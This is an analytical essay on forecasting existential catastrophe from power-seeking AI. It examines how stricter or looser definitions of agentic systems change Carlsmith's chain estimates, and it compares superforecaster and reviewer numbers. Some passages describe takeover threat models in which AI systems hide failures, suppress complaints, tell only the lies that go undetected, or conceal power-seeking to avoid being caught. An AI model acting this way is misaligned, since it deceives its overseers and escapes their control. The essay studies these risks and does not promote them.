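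The answer also depends on whether one counts the systems separately or together, as it did with the automated chief executive. Carlsmith's preferred strict standard describes a level of automation that thousands of specialised systems could reach together, even if each could do only one job. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagines people delegating their work to 100 billion AI employees. Together the employees are much more powerful than humans, and people eventually can't reverse the change because almost everyone doing anything in the world, including the AI employees, doesn't want it reversed. A forecaster could say that this workforce meets the strict capability condition if she counts it as one system, but she might say that none of the employees meets it if she counts each separately.

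Capability is only one of the conditions for being an APS system, though. The systems in Christiano's cascading failure share no plan, unlike the modules of the automated chief executive, so even a forecaster who is willing to count a group as one APS system should hesitate to count this one. If none of the systems qualifies individually either, the catastrophe falls below the strict threshold.

### Losing control without a takeover

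The first half of *What failure looks like* describes a slower process. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure, and what people can measure often differs from what they want. For example, reducing reported crime is easier than preventing crime. As police forces rely more on AI, they could improve their figures by hiding their failures and suppressing complaints, and companies could raise their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. People would correct the measures until the corrections became too complicated for them to work out. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

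*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could lose control "without any coordinated power-seeking". It claims that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers. If AI systems did the work, people would lose most of their wages and with them much of their influence over what companies produce. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would also have less reason to represent its citizens.

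Individual companies and countries would find it hard to resist. A company that insisted on human decisions would lose business to faster competitors, and companies would use their growing wealth to influence politics against voters who wanted to protect human jobs. People might end up comfortable but powerless, or unable to afford land and energy in a fast-growing economy. Kulveit and colleagues consider either outcome an enormous loss, and think that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent it.

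Whether these scenarios belong in total risk depends on how the AI systems get their power. If a police system silences its critics because its developers rewarded it for keeping complaints low, this is misaligned power-seeking, since a problem with its objectives has given it power they didn't intend. If it only records burglaries as lost property, it is misaligned but isn't seeking power. If a city council gives an AI control of the budget because it is better at budgeting, the system may have done what its designers wanted. Christiano's slower scenario could include all of these cases. Kulveit and colleagues' scenario needs only cases like the budget one, although they also expect AI systems to pursue existing bad incentives more effectively, which could easily produce some of the others.

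Loosening the threshold can't bring the city council's mistake into the chain estimate, because no AI in that case has sought power in an unintended way. Carlsmith also deliberately leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives power to the wrong people. A forecaster who worries mainly about people handing over control can therefore accept a stricter threshold without losing anything from her estimate, because her main worry was never in it. To include that worry, she needs a broader definition of the risk.

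A gradual loss of control doesn't have to involve weak systems either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and caused by many agents, but lists the level of competency as variable. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, observes that they all assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while humans lose power. If progress continues, the systems that complete the process will be much more capable than those that began it. Suppose in-between systems start manipulating governments in 2030 and strict systems take the last important decisions away from people in 2060. If the strict systems were also seeking power in misaligned ways, the catastrophe counts under both thresholds, so tightening the threshold lowers the probability of catastrophe less than the slow start suggests.

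### What forecasters leave out

Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two to his lower bound, but only part of that is for systems too weak to qualify as APS under his loose threshold. The rest covers some scenarios with APS systems. His 5 percent already includes the risk from systems that meet his threshold but not a stricter one, and he doesn't say how much of it they contribute.

In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith names the main cases he thinks the premises miss. In some, the incentives to build APS systems are too weak to satisfy his premise, and in others, alignment is easy but "we mess up anyway". He doubts that these account for anything close to half of the risk from power-seeking AI. Soares adds unintended deployment and a general category of surprising failures. Neither man singles out weaker systems as a large omission.

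Eli Lifland, a forecaster who reviewed Carlsmith's report, assigns more probability to catastrophes outside the six premises. He puts the product of the premises at about 30 percent and the probability of any existential catastrophe involving AI at about 35 to 40 percent. The difference of 5 to 10 points is an upper limit on the risk he thinks the premises miss, because the second estimate also includes deliberate misuse by people.

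Lifland also objects that the premises lead readers to focus on whether some particular system or group of systems will disempower humanity. He thinks they should also ask whether the world will reach a state in which nobody deploys a system that could. That is harder to achieve because new developers keep gaining the ability to build one. Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would bring in too many other risks, but he agreed that his report could say more about the need for such a state. Lifland's point may matter even more under a loose threshold, since more developers can presumably build weaker systems and all of them have to be careful.

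The forecasting group Samotsvety, to which Lifland belongs, asked its members for the probability of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, "barring pre-APS-AI catastrophe". This wording excludes catastrophes that happen before APS systems arrive. Suppose a member sees a 10 percent chance of such a catastrophe and a 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if it doesn't happen. Her answer is 20 percent whether the earlier danger comes mostly from weak AI systems or from nuclear war, so it doesn't show how dangerous she thinks systems below the threshold are before APS systems arrive.

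A stricter definition of APS systems widens this exclusion. APS systems then arrive later, and anything that systems meeting only the looser definition do before then falls outside the question. Once APS systems exist, a takeover by weaker systems counts, because the question covers misaligned AI in general.

### Warning shots and defence

Weaker systems can also change how dangerous stronger ones are. Carlsmith expects people to catch and stop comparatively weak, strategically aware systems that seek power. He calls these cases *warning shots*, and the Hugging Face attack fits the description well. Warning shots are partly why he gives a 35 percent chance that the high-impact failures premise is false. After a serious failure, companies might recall products and governments might pass laws or make international agreements. Similarly, nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States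 to cut back on nuclear power.

Accidents with in-between systems could change the risk from strict systems by more than the in-between systems add directly. Suppose strict systems have a 40 percent chance of becoming feasible. Once feasible, they have an 8 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if the world has responded well to earlier failures, and a 16 percent chance if it hasn't. If the chance of a good response is 50 percent, strict systems contribute 4.8 percentage points of risk. If a series of frightening accidents with in-between systems raises that chance to 75 percent, strict systems contribute 4.0 points. The accidents would then reduce total risk unless in-between systems also added at least 0.8 points by causing catastrophes themselves.

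Carlsmith gives three reasons not to rely on this. The first is that people may notice a problem without being able to solve it. If developers punish a system for lying, it may learn to tell only the lies they can't detect.

The second is that warnings may become rarer as systems improve, even if they become no safer. A system that understands why power is useful may also understand what happens to systems that are caught seeking it. The period of obvious misbehaviour could therefore be short or never happen, and people could conclude that they had fixed the problem or that only stupid systems had it.

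Finally, some developers may carry on regardless because they are less worried or have more to gain, and their competitors may feel they have to follow. Carlsmith compares this to climate change. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to reach a consensus in the 1980s, and emissions were still a growing problem when he wrote.

Soares is more pessimistic. If the range of capability between harmless and lethal systems is narrow, there will be few large warnings, and he expects people to waste any they get. He describes the coronavirus pandemic as a ten-trillion-dollar warning that still wouldn't lead the world to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith finds this example fairly compelling but points to the strong reaction to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were much smaller disasters. He thinks that if a rogue AI killed 50 million people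 before anyone stopped it, governments might ban research and threaten to bomb other countries' computing centres. Soares agrees that this might change people's minds, but he doesn't expect an AI that could kill 50 million people to be unable to kill everyone else.

Christiano raises a problem that applies even if the band of in-between systems is wide. If people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one, and they may be unwilling to pay for expensive precautions until they do. Handling in-between systems well could therefore leave the world less prepared for systems that meet the strict definition.

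A less alarming use of in-between systems is defence. Carlsmith expects people to use AI that doesn't plan, or that plans only for narrow or short-term tasks, to watch for dangerous behaviour and respond to it. A strict system would then face much better security than a hacker faced in 2021. But if safe defensive systems are slower or less capable than risky ones, careful people will be at a disadvantage. Christiano also warns that automated defences can come to seek influence.

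Other changes would help a misaligned system. Carlsmith notes that such a system can take over an automated factory or weapons system more easily than one that needs human workers, and in-between systems may be running many automated factories and weapons systems by the time strict systems exist. A forecaster estimating the conditional risk under a strict threshold should therefore imagine strict systems arriving in a world with better monitoring and more automated factories and weapons than today's.

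## What forecasters' numbers show under different thresholds

In 2023, Good Judgment's superforecasters estimated the probabilities of two AI milestones, AGI and Carlsmith's APS systems, and of a catastrophe from each. Their forecasts are the closest thing to a test of whether people raise the conditional risk when the definition becomes stricter. They thought AGI was half as likely as APS systems by 2070 and gave it almost five times the conditional risk. But the deadlines in the two catastrophe questions were 130 years apart, which could explain the whole difference in risk.

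### One panel, two milestones

Open Philanthropy commissioned the same reviewers to answer both sets of questions and recommended a $231,000 contract for the work. The reviewers first forecast alone, then debated with other superforecasters on a shared platform. The table shows the medians of everyone's last forecasts in May 2023, along with two calculated figures. The conditional risk for APS systems is 1 percent divided by 0.80, and the overall risk for AGI is 6 percent multiplied by 0.40.

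| | APS systems | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | Possible and financially feasible to build by 2070 | Exists by 1 January 2070 |
| Probability of the milestone | 80% | 40% |
| Catastrophe | All six of Carlsmith's premises are true by 2070 | By 2200, humanity goes extinct or has its future potential drastically curtailed, due to loss of control of AGI |
| Conditional risk | 1.25% | 6% |
| Overall risk | 1% | 2.4% |

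If every AGI were an APS system and the questions otherwise matched, these figures couldn't all be right. Halving the probability of the milestone can at most double the conditional risk, from 1.25 to 2.5 percent. The panel gave 6 percent, which would make AGI alone more likely to cause a catastrophe than all APS systems, AGI included.

The different deadlines can remove this conflict. The panel gave AGI a 12 percent chance of existing by 2043 and a 40 percent chance by 2070. If the probability rises evenly between those dates, the median arrival date for an AGI that exists by 2070 is about 2051. That is 19 years before Carlsmith's deadline and 149 years before 2200. If the panel's 6 percent risk is spread evenly over the 149 years, about 0.8 percentage points of it fall before 2070. Multiplying this by the 40 percent chance of AGI gives an overall risk by 2070 of about 0.3 percent, well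 below the 1 percent for APS systems.

This correction may also undo the apparent trade-off, because a conditional risk of 0.8 percent for AGI is lower than the 1.25 percent for APS systems. The AGI figure exceeds the APS figure only if more than about 21 percent of the risk falls before 2070. If more than about 42 percent falls before then, the overall risk from AGI exceeds 1 percent and the conflict returns. Nobody asked the panel how it would divide the risk between the years before and after 2070.

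Another project suggests that it is realistic to assume sceptical superforecasters spread their probability evenly over time. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who doubted that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were worried about it. The sceptics' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent, but they gave 30 percent to a broader set of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including major falls in population and very low self-reported well-being. They spread this probability fairly evenly over the thousand years, while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. The later deadline and broader outcome therefore made the sceptics' figure 250 times as high.

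### Differences in wording

Good Judgment's AGI question may also cover more kinds of catastrophe than Carlsmith's argument does. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes four kinds of AI risk: intentional (such as malicious use), structural (such as arms races), accidental (such as complex systems interacting badly) and agentic (where a system's goals conflict with those of its operators). Carlsmith's premises concern only agentic risk, but a superforecaster could reasonably count some accidents as "loss of control of AGI" even if no AI sought power.

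The AGI question also doesn't require alignment to be difficult. The panel gave Carlsmith's alignment premise a 58 percent chance of being true, assuming that APS systems are feasible and people have strong incentives to build them. In the other 42 percent of cases, a catastrophe would count towards the AGI figure but not the six-premise figure.

It isn't clear that AGI is the stricter milestone either. The AGI questions closely follow ones from the FTX Future Fund, the philanthropic fund that first proposed the project, which defined AGI roughly as AI that transforms the world as profoundly as cheap machines able to replace all human labour would. If the panel used this definition, Drexler's specialised services could count as AGI without being APS systems, and a narrow hacking system with plans and strategic awareness could be an APS system without being AGI. Neither definition would then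 be stricter than the other, so the rule that a stricter definition can't have a higher overall risk wouldn't apply.

The AGI milestone is stricter in one respect, because it requires someone to actually build the system. Carlsmith says probabilities of 40 percent for AGI and 80 percent for APS systems are technically compatible, but he questions whether the definitions differ enough to justify so large a gap.

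The gap was even larger for another group of superforecasters. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports that superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave a 50 percent chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060. In a survey after the tournament, which only some of them answered, they gave only a 13 percent chance of AGI by 2070, using a definition very close to the FTX Future Fund's. If Good Judgment's panel had the same definition in mind, its 40 percent forecast was about three times as high. The difference between the two groups' AGI forecasts would then be larger than the difference between the Good Judgment panel's forecasts for its two milestones.

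### What medians can hide

The panel's medians could look contradictory even if no forecaster had made a mistake and the questions used the same deadline, the same catastrophe and properly ordered definitions. The three invented forecasters below reproduce all four of the panel's published figures.

| Forecaster | APS systems feasible | Overall risk from APS systems | AGI exists | Conditional risk from AGI | Overall risk from AGI |
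|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 0.5% | 40% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Ben | 60% | 1% | 10% | 6% | 0.6% |
| Clara | 95% | 10% | 90% | 10% | 9% |
| Median | 80% | 1% | 40% | 6% | 0.6% |

Each of them gives AGI a lower overall risk than APS systems, as the inequality requires. But multiplying the median probability of AGI (40 percent) by the median conditional risk (6 percent) gives 2.4 percent, four times the true median overall risk of 0.6 percent, because the first median comes from Anna and the second from Ben. Multiplying medians can also misstate the overall risk when applied to Carlsmith's six premises. The product of the panel's medians for them is about 0.2 percent, although its median for the overall risk was 1 percent.

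Checking whether any forecaster was incoherent would require each person's answers to both sets of questions. The public spreadsheet lists individual answers about APS systems, from before the group discussion, but only the group's medians for AGI. Some of the individual APS answers are still hard to reconcile with each other. One superforecaster with AI expertise gave the first five premises probabilities that multiply to about 4 percent, then put the overall risk at 15 percent, although the probability that all six premises are true can't exceed the probability that the first five are. He may have had a broader catastrophe in mind or not checked the multiplication. Another forecaster gave an overall risk of "20% or around 0%".

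So incoherence may have contributed to the panel's figures, but they don't require it. The deadlines alone are enough to explain them.

The superforecaster who used two definitions of strategic awareness gave answers to the timelines premise that average 91.5 percent. If this is a simple average, the lower answer is at least 83 percent, because neither can exceed 100 percent. The two answers therefore differ by at most 17 points. A rise of at most a fifth in the conditional risk would have fully offset that difference, and a rise that small would be hard to detect in forecasts this rough.

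Lifland's group, Samotsvety, also answered questions about both APS systems and AGI. Its 11 forecasters gave a 25 percent chance of a misaligned AI takeover by 2100, barring a catastrophe before APS systems, and a 38 percent chance of existential catastrophe from AI if somebody develops AGI by 2070. They gave AGI a 32 percent chance of arriving within 20 years and a 73 percent chance by 2100, so their probability for 2070 should lie between the two. Multiplying that range by 38 percent gives a 12 to 28 percent chance that somebody develops AGI by 2070 and AI causes an existential catastrophe. This could be well below the 25 percent takeover estimate or slightly above it. The 38 percent also includes existential catastrophes that AI might cause without a takeover.

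No newer survey seems to have asked one group about the risk under two definitions of AI while keeping the deadline and the catastrophe the same.

### Comparing the reviewers

The trade-off may also appear in Carlsmith's table of probabilities from the 12 people who reviewed his report for Open Philanthropy. They include the philosophers Ben Levinstein and Christian Tarsney, the AI researchers Daniel Kokotajlo and Neel Nanda, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who described himself as less steeped in the AI debate. The last column gives each reviewer's conditional risk, which is their overall estimate divided by their timelines probability. If reviewers with stricter definitions gave lower timelines probabilities and higher conditional risks, those two columns should tend to move in opposite directions.

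| Reviewer | Timelines | Overall risk by 2070 | Conditional risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 10% | 2% | 20% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| Lifland | 65% | 30% | 46% |
| Nanda | 65% | 9% | 14% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 12% | 16% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 0.00002% | 0.00003% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 65% | 84% |
| Soares | 85% | above 77% | above 90% |
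| First anonymous reviewer | 90% | 2% | 2.2% |
| Second anonymous reviewer | above 99% | below 0.001% | below about 0.001% |

A rank correlation measures how similar two orderings are. It is 1 if they are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and around 0 if they are unrelated. It suits this table because it uses only the order of the entries, so it can be calculated even when an entry is a bound such as "above 77%". Soares has the highest conditional risk whatever his exact figure is. The second anonymous reviewer's conditional risk could be just above or just below Thorstad's, so the correlation is either 0.01 or −0.02.

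Carlsmith notes that the document is ambiguous about whether this reviewer meant "above 99%" or "above 0.99%", which is roughly 1 percent. If the reviewer meant 0.99%, their timelines probability is the lowest instead of the highest, and the correlation rises to between 0.39 and 0.45. Leaving the reviewer out gives a correlation of 0.28. With only 12 people, any correlation between about −0.6 and 0.6 could easily arise by chance, so even the largest of these values is weak evidence of a relationship.

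None of the calculations shows the negative correlation that a trade-off would produce. This is a little surprising, because dividing by the timelines probability makes a negative correlation more likely. If a reviewer's timelines figure is too low but their overall risk is right, the division makes the conditional risk too high. The superforecasters' individual answers show no trade-off either, with a rank correlation of about 0.1 among the 18 who gave usable numbers.

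Each reviewer might still give a lower chance of feasibility and a higher conditional risk under a stricter definition, even if a comparison between reviewers doesn't show this. For example, an optimist might give loosely defined systems an 80 percent chance of becoming feasible and a 2 percent conditional risk, and strictly defined ones 50 and 3 percent. A pessimist might give 90 and 40 percent under the loose definition, and 70 and 50 percent under the strict one. If the optimist uses the strict definition and the pessimist the loose one, a survey records a conditional risk of 3 percent under the strict definition and 40 percent under the loose one, because their difference in outlook is much larger than the effect of the definition.

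Real differences in outlook can be even larger. The Forecasting Research Institute gave a sceptical group and a worried group the same definition of "powerful AI", as AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 percent of economically relevant domains. The sceptics' median probability that it would exist by 2100 was 90 percent, and the worried group's was 88 percent. But the worried group's probability of existential catastrophe by then was 20 percent, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12 percent. A change in definition that doubled someone's conditional risk would be very hard to see among differences that large.

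### Different definitions or different views of the world

The reviewers could interpret Carlsmith's terms in their own way. Their instructions, in Aschenbrenner (2021), *Alignment report reviewer questions*, were to give rough probabilities for "imprecisely operationalized claims" and only "a loose sense" of what they thought of each. Garfinkel's copy has the same wording.

The limits on cancellation help show whether forecasters disagree about definitions or about the world. If a forecaster agrees with Carlsmith about the world, a stricter threshold can't raise the overall risk above his 5.1 percent. A looser threshold can lower the product of the six premises' probabilities below that figure only by making alignment look easier.

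Wallace's numbers are what one might expect from someone who read the definition more strictly and pictured very powerful machines. His timelines probability is 10 percent against Carlsmith's 65, and his conditional risk is 20 percent against 7.9. His conditional risk would have to be 51 percent to fully offset his lower timelines probability, so it offsets only part of the difference. It is higher than Carlsmith's because of the premises on high-impact failures, which he gives 95 percent, and disempowerment, which he gives 75. He gives alignment difficulty only 30 percent, less than Carlsmith does.

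But as Carlsmith summarizes his objections, Wallace expects longer timelines, suspects that building such systems requires understanding their goals, and doubts that anyone will teach an AI its goals with anything as crude as training data. Carlsmith doesn't mention a stricter definition. Wallace's objections are claims about how AI will develop, and they could lead to the same probabilities even if he and Carlsmith agreed about exactly which systems count.

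Wallace and the first anonymous reviewer both put the overall risk at 2 percent, but the match is probably a coincidence. Wallace's timelines probability is 10 percent and the other reviewer's is 90, while Wallace's conditional risk is nine times higher. These numbers can mislead because a strict definition and a loose one cancelling out would produce the same pattern. The anonymous reviewer's stated reasons are different from that explanation. This reviewer gives only a 10 percent chance to high-impact failures, because warning shots and people's responses to them should prevent most of the damage.

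A looser definition more naturally explains the numbers from the second anonymous reviewer, who had reservations about how Carlsmith defines APS systems. If "above 99%" is the right reading, the reviewer may have thought that systems much like those of 2021 nearly qualified already. The reviewer also gave more than 80 percent to high-impact failures but far less than 1 percent to disempowerment, which would make sense for systems that can do great damage but can't take over.

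The reviewer's overall risk estimate is below 0.001 percent because of their low figure for disempowerment, not an answer about alignment, so a loose definition can't explain it. Either the reviewer thinks the dangerous systems are at least 5,000 times less dangerous than Carlsmith does, or the reviewer misread a premise. Carlsmith suspects they misread the last premise, to which they gave far less than 0.1 percent. Correcting that answer would still leave their figure for disempowerment far below Carlsmith's 40 percent.

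Thorstad also wanted more clarity about what planning means and how much strategic awareness a system needs. His overall risk estimate is about 250,000 times lower than Carlsmith's. The largest part of the gap comes from alignment difficulty, to which he gives 0.1 percent and Carlsmith gives 40 percent. A loose definition could account for some of that difference, but with Carlsmith's 40 percent in place of his own figure, Thorstad's overall estimate would still be almost 600 times lower, mainly because he gives disempowerment a probability of 0.5 percent.

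Thorstad also argues, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument from power-seeking. If he is right, a system can meet every condition in Carlsmith's definition and still have little tendency to disempower anyone. Changing the threshold wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about how such systems behave.

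Aschenbrenner, more clearly than the other reviewers, seems to have pictured a different kind of system from the one Carlsmith defines. He expects people to defend themselves against a misaligned APS system with "human-level language models" and many extremely capable narrow AIs. Under Carlsmith's loose threshold, some of those defenders could be APS systems themselves, if they plan and understand power. Carlsmith replies that generality isn't strictly part of the definition.

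A stricter definition of agentic AI would help explain why Aschenbrenner gives the timelines premise a probability of only 25 percent. His conditional risk is 2 percent, about a quarter of Carlsmith's. A stricter definition could explain that gap only if the systems it excludes caused most of the harm, but Aschenbrenner expects those systems to help people keep control.

He argues that competition will restrain misaligned AI as it restrains Amazon and China, both of which he considers somewhat misaligned with human interests. If an AI started to take over, he would have the US Navy stop shipments of computing hardware and use missiles to destroy the AI's data centres. Carlsmith answers that rival AI systems could hold one another in check while humans lost power to all of them, just as chimpanzees have very little say in the world even though no single human has taken it over. Carlsmith also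 doubts that controlling computing power would be so easy, because misaligned systems could get more of it by hacking, buying or persuading people.

If Aschenbrenner did have a stricter threshold in mind, that alone should have raised his conditional risk above Carlsmith's. In that case, the two must disagree about the world even more than the gap between their estimates shows.

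## Why estimates can change when beliefs about the world have not

If a forecaster adopts a stricter definition of an APS system but keeps her old conditional risk, her overall estimate falls even though she has learned nothing about AI. In the earlier example, this lowered Carlsmith's estimate from 5.1 percent to 3.2 percent. The forecaster may not have noticed that the later premises now refer to different systems. The argument spells out the definition only in the timelines premise, so people think to revise that premise's probability.

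### Two readings in one chain

It is also easy to use both definitions at once. Suppose a forecaster has thought carefully about a loose and a strict threshold and arrived at these invented credences:

| Premise | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 90% | 45% |
| Incentives | 80% | 80% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% |
| High-impact failures | 55% | 60% |
| Disempowerment | 35% | 45% |
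| Catastrophe | 95% | 95% |
| Chain estimate | 5.3% | 4.6% |

The two estimates are close together, as they should be if she thinks in-between systems add only a little danger. But she gets 9.2 percent if she reads the timelines premise loosely and the other five strictly, and 2.6 percent if she does the reverse. Both products are wrong, even though she holds every credence in them.

Even a partial switch between definitions can distort her estimate. If she pictures a strict system for the disempowerment premise but uses the loose column for all the others, her estimate rises from 5.3 to 6.8 percent.

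Combining the timelines probability for a loose threshold with the conditional risk for a strict one always overstates the danger from systems that meet the strict threshold, because those systems are less likely to be feasible than the loose probability implies. If conditional risk is higher under the strict threshold, as it is here, this combination also overstates the danger under the loose threshold, and the reverse combination understates the danger under both. If conditional risk were lower under the strict threshold, the first combination would understate the danger under the loose threshold, and the reverse combination would overstate it under the strict threshold.

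The everyday meaning of "agentic AI" makes this mistake easy to make. Carlsmith chose his credences for APS systems, and an agent that books flights needn't be one. But a reader who knows that companies already use AI agents might set the timelines premise to 100 percent and keep Carlsmith's other credences, which gives 7.9 percent. Nobody could find the mistake from her six numbers alone, because a person who believed APS systems had arrived might write down the same ones.

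### Supposing something is not like learning it

Even a forecaster who sticks to one definition has to imagine a world in which the earlier premises are true. In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) found that people can be bad at this. They asked three groups of 20 Princeton undergraduates how likely Bill Clinton was to have won or lost particular swing states in the 1992 presidential election. The first group got no further information and gave an average probability of 51 percent. The second group supposed that Clinton had the same result in another state, and averaged 53 percent. The third group watched the experimenter look up that result on a website, and averaged 64 percent.

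Learning a result moved the average by 13 points, while supposing the same result moved it by 2, which could be due to chance. The students who supposed the result were about as accurate as someone who always answered 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues suggest that these students may have suffered from "a deficit of imagination".

The election experiment doesn't show that people always adjust too little. In two earlier experiments with decks of cards, students either saw one half of a card or supposed what was on it. Those who supposed made larger errors about the other half, but in one of the experiments they also gave the more extreme answers. The election experiment also used undergraduates rather than practised forecasters, and seeing a result on a website may make it more vivid as well as more certain.

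Still, estimating the conditional risk requires this kind of supposition. Suppose a forecaster who adopts a stricter threshold ought to raise her conditional risk from 7.9 to 12.8 percent, which would keep her chain estimate at 5.1 percent. If she makes only two thirteenths of that adjustment, as the students did, her conditional risk rises to only about 8.7 percent and her chain estimate falls to 3.5 percent. The ratio comes from an election quiz and shouldn't be applied literally to AI, but even an ordinary error of this kind can affect the estimate.

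The same difficulty affects the later premises under any definition. If companies have already deployed misaligned systems that did a trillion dollars of damage, testing, regulation and ordinary caution have all failed. A forecaster who fully accounted for this would probably be more pessimistic about what happens next. Carlsmith notes that arguments like his may be biased because people can't adequately imagine updating on the earlier premises, and so treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

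### The multiple stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, thinks problems like this make the whole method unreliable. He argues that one can make almost anything look improbable by listing enough stages that must happen first, assigning each a probability and multiplying the probabilities. This is known as the *multiple stage fallacy*.

Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the charge with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 percent chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, reasoning that Trump had to pass six stages and had at best a 50 percent chance at each. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75 percent.

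Silver's low initial estimate may have been reasonable, since Trump surprised many people. His mistake was more likely in his estimates for the later stages. He seems to have imagined the weak candidate he saw in August struggling to collect delegates in the spring, instead of a candidate who had already won several contests he was expected to lose. But the comparison is a little unfair to Silver, because traders in March knew more than that Trump had passed four stages. That extra information must explain some of the gap between 25 and 75 percent.

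A second part of the charge is that people tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so each added stage lowers the product too far. If six premises each deserve 95 percent, the product should be about 74 percent, but someone who never goes above 80 percent will get at most about 26 percent. Arbital adds that readers who have learned about the dangers of overconfidence may be especially prone to this, and that a motivated sceptic will be tempted to list more stages.

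Avoiding extreme probabilities can also push an estimate up. Thorstad gives alignment difficulty a probability of 0.1 percent. Someone who shared his view but refused to go below 5 percent would get a final estimate 50 times too high. Avoiding extremes can also make the effect of a new definition look smaller. Suppose the timelines premise should get 97 percent under a loose threshold and 20 percent under a strict one, but a forecaster says 85 and 35. She will think a 2.4-fold rise in the conditional risk would keep the chain estimate unchanged when moving to the strict one, but it would take an almost fivefold rise.

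Multiplying the probabilities of a series of stages can also leave out other routes to the same outcome. Silver listed a convention fight as the sixth stage for Trump, but Trump collected enough delegates to avoid one. Carlsmith treats the product of his six premises' probabilities as a lower bound for the same reason.

Yudkowsky advises against ever reasoning this way because it is "a doomed methodology." Jeff Kaufman disagrees in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016). Yudkowsky had criticised his estimate of the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them) would work. Kaufman replies that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps going right, and that he saw only one main route to revival. He had also tried to imagine each step properly. For example, he thought cost was unlikely to prevent anyone from running a simulation of his brain, because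 a world that had got that far would probably have cheap and powerful computers. He concedes that this is really hard, and that the difficulty is a reason to take such forecasts less seriously.

Kaufman points out that businesses routinely use the method of multiplying stages. They estimate how many people will complete each step toward a purchase, which he thinks works much better than guessing the overall rate. This shows that the method can work, but it is weaker support for using it on AI, because a business can count how many customers complete each step, while nobody has observed a misaligned AI system trying to disempower humanity. Still, two disputed examples are very little evidence that the method usually fails.

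### Carlsmith's reply and his shorter argument

Carlsmith replies that an argument with very few premises, or a direct forecast of the conclusion, can hide how many things have to happen. Someone who asks herself whether AI will disempower humanity by 2070 might say 20 percent because she can picture it easily, without thinking through the steps. Some outcomes do require many steps, and a bias in one method doesn't show that the other is better.

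Carlsmith restated the argument with three premises to check whether the number of premises affected his answer. He gave 65 percent to APS systems becoming feasible, 35 percent to alignment being much harder than building something attractive but misaligned, and 20 percent to misaligned systems then disempowering humans on the scale of an existential catastrophe. The product is about 4.6 percent, which he rounded to 5. He lowered the second probability from 40 percent to 35 because the shorter argument no longer assumes strong incentives.

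Both estimates round to 5 percent, but the unrounded figures are not quite consistent. The shorter argument drops two requirements, strong incentives and a trillion dollars of damage, and adds none. Whenever all six of the original premises are true, the three shorter ones are true as well, so their joint probability can't be lower. Yet Carlsmith's credences give 4.6 percent for the three and 5.1 percent for the six. Raising the shorter argument's last premise from 20 to 23 percent would fix this. Carlsmith works in round numbers and asks readers to hold them lightly, so a discrepancy of half a percentage point doesn't discredit the estimate.

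The check is also less independent than it looks, because Carlsmith tried to make his probabilities consistent across all the versions and admits he was used to thinking in terms of the six premises. A better test would be to give the short version to one group and the long version to another.

He also restated the premises as ways things might go well. In the six-premise version, he gives a 35 percent chance that APS systems won't be feasible, a 20 percent chance that incentives will be weak if they are feasible, and so on, which leads to about a 95 percent chance of avoiding the catastrophe. Each figure is 100 minus the original, so the two versions had to give the same result. Only someone who came to the positive version fresh could discover a framing effect.

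### Possibilities that nobody mentions

A related problem is that people give different probabilities to the same event depending on how it is described. To explain this, the psychologists Tversky and Koehler (1994) propose in *Support Theory* that people judge descriptions rather than events. On their theory, listing the specific ways an event could happen, which they call *unpacking*, makes it seem more likely, while listing the alternatives makes it seem less likely.

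Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, tested the theory by describing a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of the doctors gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half had the same choices plus three more diagnoses, including appendicitis. The first group gave an average of 50 percent to "none of the above". The second group gave a total of 69 percent to the three added diagnoses and "none of the above", which together covered the same possibilities. The first group gave gastroenteritis 31 percent and the second gave it 16 percent, although both had read the same description of the patient.

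In another experiment, 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each estimated the chance of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for between one and ten years, or living longer. The averages added up to 164 percent. But when medical students in Toronto judged either survival or death in hospital, the two averages added up to 99 percent. People seem to neglect unmentioned possibilities rather than exaggerate the one they are asked about. This also suggests that turning a single premise from negative to positive, as Carlsmith did, may not reveal much.

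The doctors were judging lists of alternatives, any one of which could be true, while Carlsmith's six premises must all be true together, so these findings don't directly show that his premises give too low an estimate. The findings matter more for the catastrophes his premises leave out. His allowance of a percentage point or two for these is much like the doctors' "none of the above". It should grow when the threshold becomes stricter, but a forecaster who thinks of it only as "everything else" may leave it unchanged.

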